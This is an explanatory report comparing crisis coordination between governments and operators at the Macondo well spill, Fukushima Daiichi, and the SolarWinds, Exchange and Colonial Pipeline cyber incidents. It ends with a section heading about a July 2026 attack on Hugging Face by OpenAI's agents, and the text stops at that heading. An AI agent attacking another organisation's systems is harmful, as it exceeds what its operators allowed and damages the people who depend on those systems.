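BP also fired pieces of tire rubber and golf balls into the blowout preventer to clog it, a method called a junk shot. Chu's advisers had worried that the junk would block the mud or put more stress on the well. The day before the operation, a BP official assured them that BP was no longer considering the junk shot. BP used it on the second and third days anyway. Tooms said BP changed its mind after mud alone had failed. Chu had the authority to stop the whole operation, but his advisers had little control over what BP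 did during it.

BP's engineers met through the night of 28 May, sometimes behind closed doors, to find out what had gone wrong. Lars Herbst, the regional director of MMS, and Coast Guard Admiral Kevin Cook, Allen's representative in Houston, walked into one meeting and said they had a right to be there. BP's staff were surprised, because officials had not insisted on attending before.

BP's preferred explanation involved rupture disks, weak points built into one of the well's steel pipes to relieve pressure. If these had collapsed during the blowout, mud could have leaked sideways into the rock. The national laboratories calculated that only a fraction of the mud could have escaped that way, but accepted that the disks might have failed. Several government scientists later thought it more likely that the oil had been flowing too fast.

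Before the top kill, BP had told Chu and Salazar that if it failed, the company might put a second blowout preventer on top of the first and close the well. But if the disks had failed, closing the top could force oil into the rock and up through the seabed, where nobody could contain it. So BP and the government decided to collect the oil while the relief wells advanced. The low estimates may have hurt the response by making the top kill look more promising than it was and then making its failure look like evidence of a damaged well.

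Low estimates of the flow also affected plans to collect the oil. On 1 June, Suttles expected one ship to collect the "vast majority" of it. By mid-June, BP could collect or burn 25,000 barrels a day, and he was surprised that this was not enough. BP blamed a shortage of suitable ships. A senior Coast Guard official said the company had not considered ships on charter to other firms until the government pushed it to.

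### More reviewers, including BP's rivals

After the top kill, BP had to present its plans to Chu's advisers and the government scientists in Houston. The scientists wrote their own analyses, which the advisers used to question BP about what could go wrong. On 19 June the Federal On-Scene Coordinator, Rear Admiral Watson, made this review formal by ordering BP to submit each containment decision before acting on it. On 8 July, 79 days after the explosion, Allen told BP that it also needed his approval at key points. This was apparently his first directive to BP about its plans for controlling the well.

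In mid-to-late June the government also began asking BP's competitors for advice more often. They had the expertise MMS lacked, and they did not work for BP. But they competed with BP, worried about their own legal liability, and rarely saw BP's confidential data. Some conference calls had 30 or more people and no agenda. One participant was embarrassed to learn that he had been talking to Chu.

Some reviews wasted effort. Chu's advisers wanted pressure readings from the "top hat", a loose-fitting cap that BP was using to collect oil. The first gauge failed, and BP attached the second to a robot that had to stay beside the cap. When lightning stopped collection on 15 June, the pressure should have jumped, but the gauge barely moved. A senior official recalled that teams from three national laboratories had studied a gauge that was probably frozen.

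The advisers also had useful ideas. In May, Garwin suggested that BP collect oil through two smaller pipes on the blowout preventer, and BP later did so.

### Preparing to close the well

The capping stack was a smaller blowout preventer that would bolt tightly onto the original one. BP had discussed the idea within a week of the explosion, but serious planning began only in mid-June. The government pushed BP to add two pressure sensors accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch (psi). The gauge on the original preventer could be off by 400 psi.

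Senior officials in Washington approved the stack around the beginning of July, and Obama approved it after a briefing from Chu. The government then appears to have delayed installation for a few days to study the risks. On 9 July Allen allowed BP to install the stack but not to close it.

The Well Integrity Team, led by scientists from the national laboratories and the US Geological Survey, studied what would happen if the rupture disks had failed. Oil could escape into the rock about 9,000 feet below sea level and force open a crack up to the seabed. The reservoir had originally held about 110 million barrels, and in the worst case a large part of it could enter the Gulf. But if BP left the well open, or reopened it, more than 50,000 barrels a day would keep flowing out. The collection ships had never captured all of that oil and would have to leave in a hurricane.

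The team calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the seabed. Industry experts agreed that the cracks would close again if BP reopened the well quickly enough. For safety, the government set the limit at 20,000 barrels. Hickman, Hsieh and colleagues (2012), most of whom served on the team, write in *Scientific basis for safely shutting in the Macondo Well* that the two sides then agreed how long the well could stay closed at each pressure.

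| Pressure after closing | Likely explanation | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | The well is badly damaged and leaking | No more than 6 hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | The well has a leak, or the reservoir has lost more oil than expected | 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | The well is probably sound | 48 hours |

A leak of 20,000 barrels a day would reach the government's limit of 20,000 barrels in 24 hours, and a leak of 80,000 a day would reach it in six. Very high pressure was also dangerous because it might break parts of the well that were still intact.

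On 13 July, about two hours before the test, Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered. Allen postponed the test for a day, and outside experts judged overnight that the risks were manageable. Repairs to a small leak in the stack took another day. BP closed the well at 2:25 p.m. on 15 July, and the oil stopped.

### The night of 15 July

The pressure reached just over 6,600 psi, in the uncertain range, and rose only slowly. *Uncharted Waters*, from the Jackson School of Geosciences, quotes Peter Flemings, a geologist on the Well Integrity Team, recalling his reaction: "now what do we do?"

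That afternoon, a member of the team told Chu's advisers that his original model implied a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Garwin wanted BP to end the test immediately and wondered whether it was already too late. Others feared that the instruments would miss a leak. After an hour and a half, the advisers agreed that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well.

BP heard about this and asked Herbst, who had not been at the meeting, for his opinion. He looked at the data and thought the well could stay closed overnight. Cook then persuaded the senior officials by reminding them that, before the test, both sides had expected they might see a pressure like this and had agreed to allow 24 hours. The estimated leak supported his argument, because even a full day at 3,500 barrels would have used less than a fifth of the government's limit.

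The extra night gave Paul Hsieh, a Geological Survey scientist in California, time to test another explanation. Eos' *The Deepwater Horizon Disaster and Modeling Under Pressure* quotes McNutt saying that Hsieh, as "a team of one", could do the work when it mattered. BP had warned officials against sharing the market-sensitive results, and Hsieh apparently worked from a colleague's cell phone photo of the pressure curve.

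Hsieh assumed a sealed, square reservoir that had lost 55,000 barrels a day for 86 days. His model included no leak, and it closely matched the measured pressure. The earlier expectation of at least 7,500 psi had come partly from the inaccurate gauge on the old blowout preventer. Hsieh's result gave the government good reason to think the reservoir was depleted and the well was sound, though it did not rule out a leak.

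The next morning Hsieh presented his model and BP argued for keeping the well closed. People at the meeting disagree about which presentation mattered more. The government left the well shut but would review that decision every six hours, later every 12 and then every 24. BP would have to reopen the well at once if anyone found signs of a leak.

Ships and robots searched for oil or gas with sonar, cameras, underwater microphones and seismic surveys, which use sound to map the rock below the seabed. After the closure, crews completed 28 seismic surveys, sometimes four in a day. Hickman and colleagues calculated that by the 11th day, any leak at the depth that worried them most could be no larger than about 1,300 barrels a day.

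Allen extended the test by 24 hours at a time from 17 July. On 18 July crews found methane seeping from the seabed some distance from the well, but by the next day scientists had established that it was natural. Four days later a tropical storm forced some of the monitoring ships to leave, but Allen followed Chu's advice and kept the well closed. Because the extensions were short, nobody had to declare the well safe after one day of data, and each new day of pressure readings improved Hsieh's model.

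### Sealing the well

On 19 July BP proposed a static kill, which would push mud into the well while the oil was still. This would take far less force than the attempt in May. BP and the government agreed to finish lining the nearby relief well with steel and cement first, so that oil could not escape through it. A storm and debris delayed this until 2 August.

Pat Campbell, a vice president at the company that owned one of BP's well-control contractors, wrote to BP opposing the static kill. He argued that the well was known for certain to have withstood only about 6,920 psi. Tooms later said Campbell had privately told BP that he was only trying to protect his company from liability, but the Commission's staff could not confirm this. The government approved the operation on condition that BP stop if the pressure passed 8,000 psi.

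In the first test, the pressure rose by only about 35 psi. The mud had the well under control by 11 p.m. on 3 August, and Allen authorized cementing the following evening, according to IADC's *The Static Kill and the Death of the Macondo Well*. BP then finished the relief well and pumped cement into the bottom of the original. On 19 September, 152 days after the blowout, Allen declared the Macondo well "effectively dead".

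### Whether oversight prevented mistakes or cost time

Government officials thought their questions had made BP much more careful. One described BP's earlier attitude as "hope for the best, plan for the best, expect the best". The best evidence for their view is how the July test differed from the top kill. BP began the top kill without agreeing on the flow or the use of junk, but the July test had accurate sensors and limits written in advance. Government scientists also came close to reopening a sound well, a mistake that BP's resistance and the agreed 24 hours helped prevent.

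Tooms complained that theoretical scientists thought about risk differently from engineers and had slowed the work. The delays in July that can clearly be traced to government review add up to several days. The well was leaking more than 50,000 barrels a day, so those delays were serious, but a broken seabed could have been much worse.

Bud's Offshore Energy's blog post *Macondo still matters to be resolved* (2021) cites an analysis by Louisiana State University engineers (Tyagi, Smith and Bourgoyne, *Analysis of Well Containment and Control Attempts*, 2011) to argue that the top kill would probably have worked on 28 May if Chu had not stopped it over the objections of BP's engineers. Success would have ended the 87-day spill 48 days earlier.

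The well turned out to be strong enough to close, which supports part of this argument. But nobody knew that in May, and the gauge available then was poor. BP executives and members of Chu's team also told the Commission's staff that both sides had agreed to stop after the third attempt. The evidence that Chu overruled BP is therefore weak, even if the engineers were right that more pumping could have worked.

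A stronger criticism is that the government learned too late how to question BP. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) concluded in its final report that neither industry nor government had prepared adequately for the risks of drilling in deep water. Its staff had suggested that the government employ more petroleum engineers and arrange in advance how to use experts from other companies. They also wanted an accurate estimate of the flow early in any future blowout, and better gauges on blowout preventers.

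BP could afford to develop several solutions at once. One contractor recalled that if a team could not get priority at a machine shop, BP bought the shop. The staff doubted that every company drilling in deep water could pay for such an effort, and suggested that smaller companies prove, through insurance or a shared industry group, that they could respond.

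## Fukushima Daiichi: the operator, the ministry and the prime minister

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011 an earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan. The tsunami that followed knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and its staff began to lose the ability to cool the reactors. Fuel melted in three of them. Like the US government at the Macondo well, Japan's government depended on a company for information and for the people who could do the work, but it had only hours to make decisions that took weeks in the Gulf.

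The government-appointed Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations interviewed 772 people, according to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012). The committee found that the official plan placed many of the decisions at or near the plant, but that within hours ministers in Tokyo were making them.

### The plan on paper

Japan passed a nuclear emergency law after a 1999 accident at a fuel factory. A chapter of the committee's interim report, *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, sets out who was responsible for what under the law and the plans based on it.

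| Position | Place | Job under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plant manager, Masao Yoshida | The plant | Declare an emergency, notify the authorities within 15 minutes and direct the work to end the accident |
| TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu | Head office, Tokyo | Support the plant with advice, people and equipment |
| The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator, which was part of the economy ministry | The ministry's response center, Tokyo | Collect information from TEPCO and pass it to the prime minister's office |
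| The economy ministry's senior vice minister, Motohisa Ikeda | The off-site center, about 5 km from the plant | Lead the government's local headquarters and bring local authorities and TEPCO together |
| Prime Minister Naoto Kan | The prime minister's office, Tokyo | Declare a nuclear emergency and lead the national headquarters, with power to give instructions to TEPCO |

TEPCO's plan left individual measures at the plant to Yoshida, who could exceed his normal authority if the emergency required it. The prime minister could delegate some of his powers to the head of the local headquarters, so that instructions would come from someone close to the accident.

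### How decisions moved to Tokyo

The off-site center soon lost much of its communications, and its building gave too little protection against radiation. Unlike New York's emergency management office on September 11, the center had a designated backup site, in Minamisoma, but earthquake responders had already filled it. On 15 March the local headquarters moved to the prefectural government's offices instead.

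The leader of the local headquarters never formally received the prime minister's powers. At 17:42 on 11 March, the economy minister, Banri Kaieda, asked Prime Minister Kan to declare a nuclear emergency. NISA officials with Kaieda had brought a second document delegating authority to the local headquarters, but they missed the chance to get Kan's approval. The local headquarters asked about it repeatedly, and NISA did not follow up. Officials at the off-site center then made decisions about carrying out the evacuation as though they had the power, according to *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the last chapter of the committee's final report.

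Kan did not declare the emergency until 19:03. He had questioned the officials about the reactors and the law, which they could not explain well, and had then left for a meeting of party leaders. The committee thought he should have declared the emergency first and asked for details later, because reactor 1 was already without cooling.

At about 20:30 Kan went down to the crisis management center in the basement of his office, where senior officials from each ministry were gathering information. He found it too noisy and crowded, so he moved to a room on the center's underground mezzanine, where a few ministers and advisers joined him. Cell phones did not work in the crisis center, and by the evening of 12 March the group had moved again, to the fifth floor. The ministers making the decisions were therefore in a different room from the officials with the information. Nobody had invited the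 ministry that ran SPEEDI, a system for forecasting the spread of radiation, so the ministers planned evacuations without discussing its forecasts.

TEPCO's leaders were also away. Shimizu was on a business trip and tried to return by military helicopter, but the defense minister wanted to keep the helicopters for the earthquake response. Shimizu reached head office at about 9:00 on 12 March. The company's chairman, who had been abroad, arrived seven hours later.

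NISA was the official channel between TEPCO and the government, but it had little to pass on. A few TEPCO employees at NISA's response center phoned head office for news. NISA constantly told the company, "Send us accurate information, and send it quickly!" Head office had a live video link to the plant, and before dawn on 12 March officials at the off-site center could use it too. Almost nobody at the response center knew about the link, and NISA didn't send anyone to TEPCO's head office to find out more.

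### Venting, seawater and withdrawal

For the three decisions below, the people with the best information and the people who could do the work were at the plant, but it was much less clear who had final authority.

| Decision | Authority | Facts | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venting reactor 1 | Yoshida under TEPCO's plan, though the government could order it | Yoshida, once his crews had reported back | The plant's crews |
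| Injecting seawater into reactor 1 | Yoshida again. Kaieda had ordered it, and Kan could instruct TEPCO | Yoshida knew the state of the plant. The experts with Kan knew reactor physics | The plant's crews |
| Withdrawing staff | TEPCO over its own employees. Kan could instruct the company, but refusing meant asking people to risk their lives | Yoshida, who knew whom he meant to keep | The workers who would have to stay |

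Venting releases steam from the vessel that encloses a reactor, so that pressure does not break the vessel. The steam carries radioactive material, so venting also affects people outside the plant. Kan's group discussed it on the night of 11 March. The next morning the government ordered TEPCO to vent reactor 1, but the order had almost no effect on the work at the plant. NISA's staff kept asking how the preparations were going, but TEPCO's employees in the room could not tell them, because even Yoshida had to wait for news from his crews.

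Kan decided to see the plant for himself, left Tokyo by helicopter at about 6:15 and met Yoshida at about 7:11. His chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, had warned him that he might face political criticism, but Kan believed he understood nuclear technology better than his ministers. The committee found that the visit apparently did not affect the venting. It still questioned whether the prime minister should have left his office during a national disaster to visit a dangerous site where everyone was busy. At 15:36 hydrogen exploded in the building around reactor 1, and the ministers in Tokyo learned of it from television.

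By then reactor 1 needed water, even if it came from the sea. At 17:55 Kaieda ordered TEPCO to inject seawater, and he told Kan shortly after 18:00. Kan asked whether seawater could cause recriticality, a restart of the nuclear chain reaction. Haruki Madarame, chairman of the Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, did not rule it out, so Kan asked for further study. Senior people from NISA and TEPCO were also present, and none of them told him that leaving the reactor without water was clearly the greater danger.

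Shortly after 19:00 Ichiro Takekuro, a senior TEPCO executive in the room, phoned Yoshida and insisted that he suspend the seawater injection while the prime minister's office considered it, but Yoshida continued.

Kan had asked a question about seawater injection and wanted it studied, but Takekuro turned this into a demand to stop. The committee criticized TEPCO's management for making that demand with little thought. The company's plan left the decision to Yoshida, and the only government order had been to inject. He was right to continue, but the response was in trouble if its most important worker had to ignore a call from his own company.

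Usually the advice from Tokyo made little difference, because Yoshida had already done what it recommended or was about to. When the advice conflicted with his plans, TEPCO and Yoshida gave weight to it, according to the Investigation Committee's final chapter on the government's response. Besides the seawater at reactor 1, the chapter gives two examples: the use of fresh water in reactor 3, and how to lower the pressure in reactor 2 and get water into it.

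The argument over withdrawal began on the night of 14 March. An explosion at reactor 3 that morning had injured soldiers and TEPCO staff, and reactor 2 was now in serious danger. Yoshida considered sending away everyone who was not needed to control the reactors. Shimizu then phoned Kaieda, Edano and the head of NISA to ask them to approve a withdrawal if the situation grew worse. He did not clearly say that the essential staff would remain.

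Edano and Kaieda understood Shimizu to mean that TEPCO would abandon the plant. They and their advisers discussed it until about 3:00 on 15 March, unaware that from about 1:00 the pressure in reactor 2 had been low enough to pump water in. Edano then took the question to Kan, who at once rejected a complete withdrawal because he feared it would lead to the loss of the neighboring plant, Fukushima Daini, as well. At about 4:00 Kan asked Shimizu whether TEPCO meant to leave, and Shimizu replied, "That's not what we're thinking."

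Yoshida told the committee that he had always meant to keep his operators, repair teams and fire brigade at the plant. The committee's account of what TEPCO's managers told one another that night supports him and Shimizu, though both had reason to make this claim afterward. The ministers' fear was also reasonable, given what Shimizu had left out. Kan, Edano and other members of the group had phoned Yoshida directly during the crisis, and a call to ask who would stay might have saved hours of argument.

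### The joint headquarters

While they waited for Shimizu, Kan proposed a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's head office. He no longer trusted the company to keep him informed. His advisers found a clause in the emergency law that would let him order TEPCO to accept the proposal, but he did not need to use the clause because Shimizu agreed. The joint headquarters had no formal place in the law or the emergency plan.

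When the ministers arrived at TEPCO early on 15 March, they saw a video link to the plant that they had not known existed when they decided to come. For three and a half days they had relied on phone calls and on executives who often knew little more than they did. Government officials could now get news of the plant at the same time as the company, which the committee thought was a dramatic improvement.

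The government's move into TEPCO's offices helped less with problems outside the company. The prefecture's emergency center had several teams working on evacuation, but none was in charge of all of it. Staff there knew that most patients at Futaba Hospital, inside the evacuation zone, were bedridden, but did not share this within the center. On 14 March the center sent vehicles that were unsuitable for these patients, who ended up at a distant high school gymnasium. During a second rescue the next day, soldiers did not notice 35 patients in another building, and officials could not have learned about them from a video link to the reactors.

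The joint headquarters did not immediately settle who commanded the work at the plant. From 17 March soldiers, Tokyo police and Tokyo firefighters sprayed water into the pools of used fuel, and their unclear chain of command caused confusion. On 20 March Kan told the military to take the lead in agreeing on a plan with the other agencies and TEPCO, and to control the spraying from one office near the plant. This was close to unified command, although it came three days after the spraying began.

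The committee did not want future governments to copy the joint headquarters, because another power company's head office might be far from Tokyo and ministers also need information that no power company has. The committee recommended that ministers be able to see what was happening at a plant from their own offices. Under the Japanese Cabinet Office's current plan, the regulator sends staff to the operator's head office to supervise work on the reactors, while a separate local headquarters at an off-site center protects residents. The prime minister leads the national headquarters above both.

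### How far the prime minister should have gone

The committee considered it inappropriate for Kan's office to lead the work at the plant from the outset. In its view, the operator should decide first, because the operator knows the plant best. The government should monitor the operator's response and give orders only if that response is wrong or inadequate.

That rule would have prevented the call about seawater, but it depends on the government being able to recognize a bad decision. The same committee criticized TEPCO's staff for shutting down a cooling system at reactor 3 before they had another way to inject water, which left the reactor without water injection for more than six hours. At Fukushima Daini, where conditions were easier because some outside power remained, staff generally checked that a replacement system worked before switching to it. Kan was wrong to manage details from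 Tokyo, but he had good reason not to leave everything to TEPCO.

Other investigations put more emphasis on institutions than on Kan's conduct. NAIIC (2012), the first independent commission chartered by Japan's parliament, the Diet, called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its conclusions, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, traced the causes to organizations and regulation rather than to any individual's competence. A private body, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), saw the same weaknesses in crisis management during Covid-19, when another party governed Japan. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, noted in 2015 that Japan had since given its regulators clearer responsibilities and more authority. These broader explanations are persuasive because a more patient prime minister would still have had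 a regulator that could not answer his questions. But they don't excuse Kan's intervention, and the committee was right to judge it separately.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, President Jimmy Carter had one person at the plant who could answer such questions. He sent Harold Denton, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as his personal representative. Denton found "absolute chaos", according to Power Magazine, and set up direct communications with the commission's staff in Maryland. He also held regular news conferences, so the public heard from someone who understood the reactor. Carter visited only on 1 April, a day after Denton had briefed reporters, according to the dates in *Three Mile Island* (2019). The accident involved one reactor and no tsunami, so Denton's success doesn't prove that a single representative would have been enough at Fukushima.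 Kan's office did find an official to explain the reactors, Masaya Yasui, but he joined meetings in Tokyo rather than at the plant, and only from the afternoon of 13 March.

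## SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline: coordinating cyber incidents without a commander

One federal official has the legal power to direct everyone who responds to an oil spill in US coastal waters, but nobody has that power after a cyber intrusion. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41, divides the federal response to a significant cyber incident among three lead agencies and leaves companies in charge of their own networks. An incident is significant if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to such things as national security, the economy, or public health and safety.

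### Three lead agencies and a group to join them

| Work | Who leads it | Limits on the leader's power |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response: investigating the attack, identifying the attacker and disrupting the operation | The Justice Department, through the FBI | The FBI usually needs the owner's consent or a court order to enter a private network. |
| Asset response: helping victims protect and repair their systems, and warning others at risk | The Department of Homeland Security, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | CISA can give emergency orders to civilian federal agencies. It can generally only advise companies. |
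| Intelligence support: analyzing the threat and finding gaps in what the government knows | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence | It cannot direct the other two leads. |
| Keeping the victim's own business running | The victim | It controls only its own systems. |

A temporary body called the Cyber Unified Coordination Group brings the three leads together. White House committees or any two agencies that regularly work on cyber policy can create one. Other agencies, states, foreign governments and companies may join if the incident calls for it.

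The members of a Cyber Unified Coordination Group do not jointly command anyone, although the name suggests a unified command. According to PPD-41, the group is "intended to result in unity of effort and not to alter agency authorities". Command responsibilities also remain unchanged, and each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. The group can draw up a plan, but it cannot order the FBI to release evidence, an agency to switch off a server or a company to install a patch.

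It cannot order anyone to turn a system back on either. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the civilian agency that owns a system decides when to restart it, even if the incident affects several agencies. The others can only send a written recommendation.

If members of the group disagree, they can take the dispute to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee, and from there to more senior officials. Federal agencies therefore have a common superior, unlike companies or the three fire chiefs in the Pasadena exercise. When the victim is a private firm, the government offers help and generally lets the firm decide what to tell the public and other companies.

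### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software called Orion that organizations use to monitor their networks. By January 2019, intruders had broken into the company. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the attack in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The intruders hid malicious code in Orion updates that customers could download from late March to early June 2020. The code lay dormant for about two weeks and then contacted the spies, who chose which victims to pursue.

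SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update but that the spies had broken into fewer than 100. Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

The security company FireEye, itself a victim, uncovered the campaign and publicly disclosed the infected updates on 13 December 2020. The government learned about the spies in its networks from a private company that had chosen to share what it knew. That day CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion. On 16 December the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a coordination group, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA).

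The most forceful federal action therefore came three days before the group existed, and CISA took it under information security law. The group's main contribution was to keep its members informed. It met daily at first and later a few times a week. The FBI sent a team to collect evidence, CISA released a tool for detecting the intruders, and the NSA published technical advice. The group had dissolved by 19 April 2021, but in June CISA was still helping agencies remove the intruders.

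Even under a binding order, agencies could not report information they had never kept. Of the 23 civilian agencies whose reports GAO examined, 11 had enough records to work out what might have happened in their cloud systems over the previous 180 days. Six did not, and the rest gave no clear answer or said the question did not apply.

### Microsoft Exchange

In early March 2021 Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, its email software. About 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. The White House later linked the attackers to China's Ministry of State Security. The attackers could install web shells, small programs that let them back into a server even after its owner fixed the flaws.

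CISA issued an emergency order on 3 March, and a second coordination group first met 13 days later. About ten companies joined it as formal partners, a status that companies taking part in the SolarWinds group did not have.

The government needed the companies because CISA could demand reports only from federal agencies. Officials told GAO that the companies had helped them see how many servers remained unpatched, how far the attacks had spread and what was obstructing the response. All 23 civilian agencies reported that they had checked their networks for intruders and either patched or disconnected the affected servers, but server owners outside the government could ignore the same advice.

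In April the Justice Department went further and obtained a court's permission to delete web shells from hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States without first asking the owners. The FBI removed the shells but left the owners to patch the servers. The government can therefore act without a company's consent, but it needed a judge's approval for this one narrow task.

### What helped and what caused delay

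Officials from three of the four agencies in the groups told GAO that having one regular forum had improved coordination. Officials from three agencies also said that working with companies had made the response more efficient and helped the government grasp the scale of the SolarWinds attack. These officials were judging their own work, and GAO had no similar incident handled without a group for comparison. Their complaints are more convincing than their praise because they had less reason to exaggerate them.

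Sharing information was slow. Intelligence agencies, the police and companies worked under different secrecy rules, so someone often had to check who was allowed to see a document before sending it. A CISA official said that information from law enforcement was especially hard to pass on. Email was the members' only shared channel, and staff distributed information by hand. Contracts could also prevent technology suppliers from telling the government about threats they had seen on its networks.

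Agencies also kept different records of network activity. Some kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, although the SolarWinds intruders had been inside for months before anyone noticed. Only 12 of the 24 largest agencies gave GAO a report on what they had learned, and eight of those 12 said gaps in their logs and network coverage had kept them from responding quickly.

A single commander would not have solved most of these problems. Someone would still have had to check what a secret document would reveal before sharing it, and a commander could not have recovered deleted logs. A commander could have settled some of the disputes over access, but shared systems and common rules for keeping logs would have helped more.

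The government also missed a chance to learn from the arrangement. The annex requires a review of each group's response once the group dissolves, with a report due within 30 days. The National Security Council reviewed the SolarWinds response, but several officials told GAO that nobody would formally review the response to the Exchange attack, even though companies had become formal partners in that group.

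### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries fuel from Texas to New Jersey and supplies about 45 percent of what the East Coast uses. Shortly before five in the morning on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told the Senate that the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10. The criminals had attacked the company's business computers, and Colonial stopped the fuel in case they reached the systems that ran the pipeline.

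Colonial could act quickly because it owned the pipeline, employed the people who operated it and needed nobody's permission to shut it down. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, decided to pay a ransom of about $4.4 million, although the FBI advises victims not to pay. The company contacted the FBI but not CISA, whose acting director told senators four days after the attack that his agency had heard about it from the FBI.

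Agencies that had taken no part in the decision had to deal with its public consequences. Drivers in the Southeast queued for gasoline, and many stations ran out. The Transportation Department let fuel truck drivers work longer hours, the Environmental Protection Agency relaxed its fuel rules, and the Department of Homeland Security waived a law that keeps foreign ships from carrying cargo between US ports. The Energy Department worked with the states and the industry on supplies. Colonial began restarting the pipeline on 12 May.

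Requiring Colonial to consult these agencies before closing the pipeline would have been a mistake, since an attacker with access to the controls might have damaged it while they talked. But the government had time to question Colonial's judgment about the restart, because the company had several days to consider it, and each day of the closure harmed the public. In an infographic published that month, GAO called for better preparation by both government and industry. Later in May, the Transportation Security Administration, which regulates pipeline security, began requiring pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA.

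### Why cyber policy depends on consent

Cyber incidents have no single commander largely because companies own most of the networks the government wants to protect, and only their staff have the passwords. At a fire, by contrast, the government can close the road and send its own engines. There are also too many victims for one organization to manage. Fire officers consider a span of control of five best, and at that ratio 100 organizations would need 25 supervisors and 18,000 would need about 4,500. And an intrusion has no single site where everyone must report to the same command post. Some victims may be in other countries, where a US commander would have no authority.

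Unlike a fire or an oil spill, an attacker can watch the response and adapt to it. If one victim removes the attacker early, the attacker may hide more carefully in the other victims' networks. Responders therefore have to limit who knows their plans, which slows the sharing of information. But they may also need to act at the same moment, which is difficult to arrange when every owner decides separately.

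This need for simultaneous action is the best argument for a commander. The FBI may want to leave an intruder alone for a few days to find out who it is, while CISA wants every victim to lock the intruder out immediately. Each agency leads its own part of the response, so neither can overrule the other. Taking such a dispute to the White House may do little harm during a long spying campaign, but the delay could be disastrous in an attack that spreads within minutes.

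Attacks on flaws in PHP, a programming language used by up to 70 percent of websites, are a recent example of that speed. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying it saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks within 45 minutes of the public announcement. PHP's developers released a patch on 21 October 2026. CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to install it and only encouraged everyone else to do so.

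Coordination without a commander also did some good in that case. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that PHP's volunteer and professional developers led the work on the patch. OpenAI said it had spent two months working with them, other companies and government agencies to prepare protections before the announcement, though this is the company's account of its own contribution. A federal commander probably would not have gotten the patch written faster.

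The best argument against a commander is that an order suitable for most networks may break some of them. Only the hospital itself is likely to know that its old scheduling system will fail after an update. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that patches for flaws found by AI had caused a string of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies. A commander who told everyone to patch on the same night could cause many such failures at once. Companies might also be slower to report an intrusion if doing so meant losing control of their networks.

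The argument against a commander is stronger for most of the work, because repairing a network depends on local knowledge. But a few decisions, such as when to cut off an attacker, are useless unless many organizations carry them out together. The agencies and companies could agree beforehand on who will choose the moment for those, and the networks' owners could keep control of everything else.

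The FBI's September 2026 strategy offers a looser solution. In its "best athlete" model, the partner with the strongest authority, access or capability leads each phase, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026). This could work well when the partners agree on who that is. But when one has the authority and another has the access, as the US government and BP did at the Macondo well, someone has to choose between them.

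### The rules in late 2026

PPD-41 appears to still be in force. In March 2025, President Trump ordered a review of national preparedness and response policies in *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. The order lists the 2003 directive that created NIMS among the policies to review, but it does not list PPD-41. The list was not exhaustive, so PPD-41 may still have been reviewed.

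The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, published in 2016, turns PPD-41 into more detailed guidance. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) promised an updated plan by the end of 2024. That December, CISA released the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024), which was explicitly not the government's final position. The public had until 15 January 2025 to comment, according to Federal News Network's *CISA lays out how agencies, industry should respond to major cyber incidents*. There is no sign of a final version as of November 2026. The existing plan is therefore older than CISA, which was founded in 2018 and now leads one of the three parts of the response.

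The government has meanwhile gained more power over its own systems. A June 2026 memorandum lets the director of the NSA issue emergency directives to agencies that run national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Gold Eagle, a group set up that summer to coordinate work on flaws that AI finds, includes companies but relies on the government's existing authority, according to Verdict's *US launches AI-powered cybersecurity group for vulnerability response*.

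Companies still have wide discretion, even over whether to tell CISA about an attack. A 2022 law would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But the rule to implement it was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

That month the White House also announced that it would reorganize its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* did not give a completion date. The change could affect who hears disputes from a coordination group, because PPD-41 assigns them to a committee chaired by the White House's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor.

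## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

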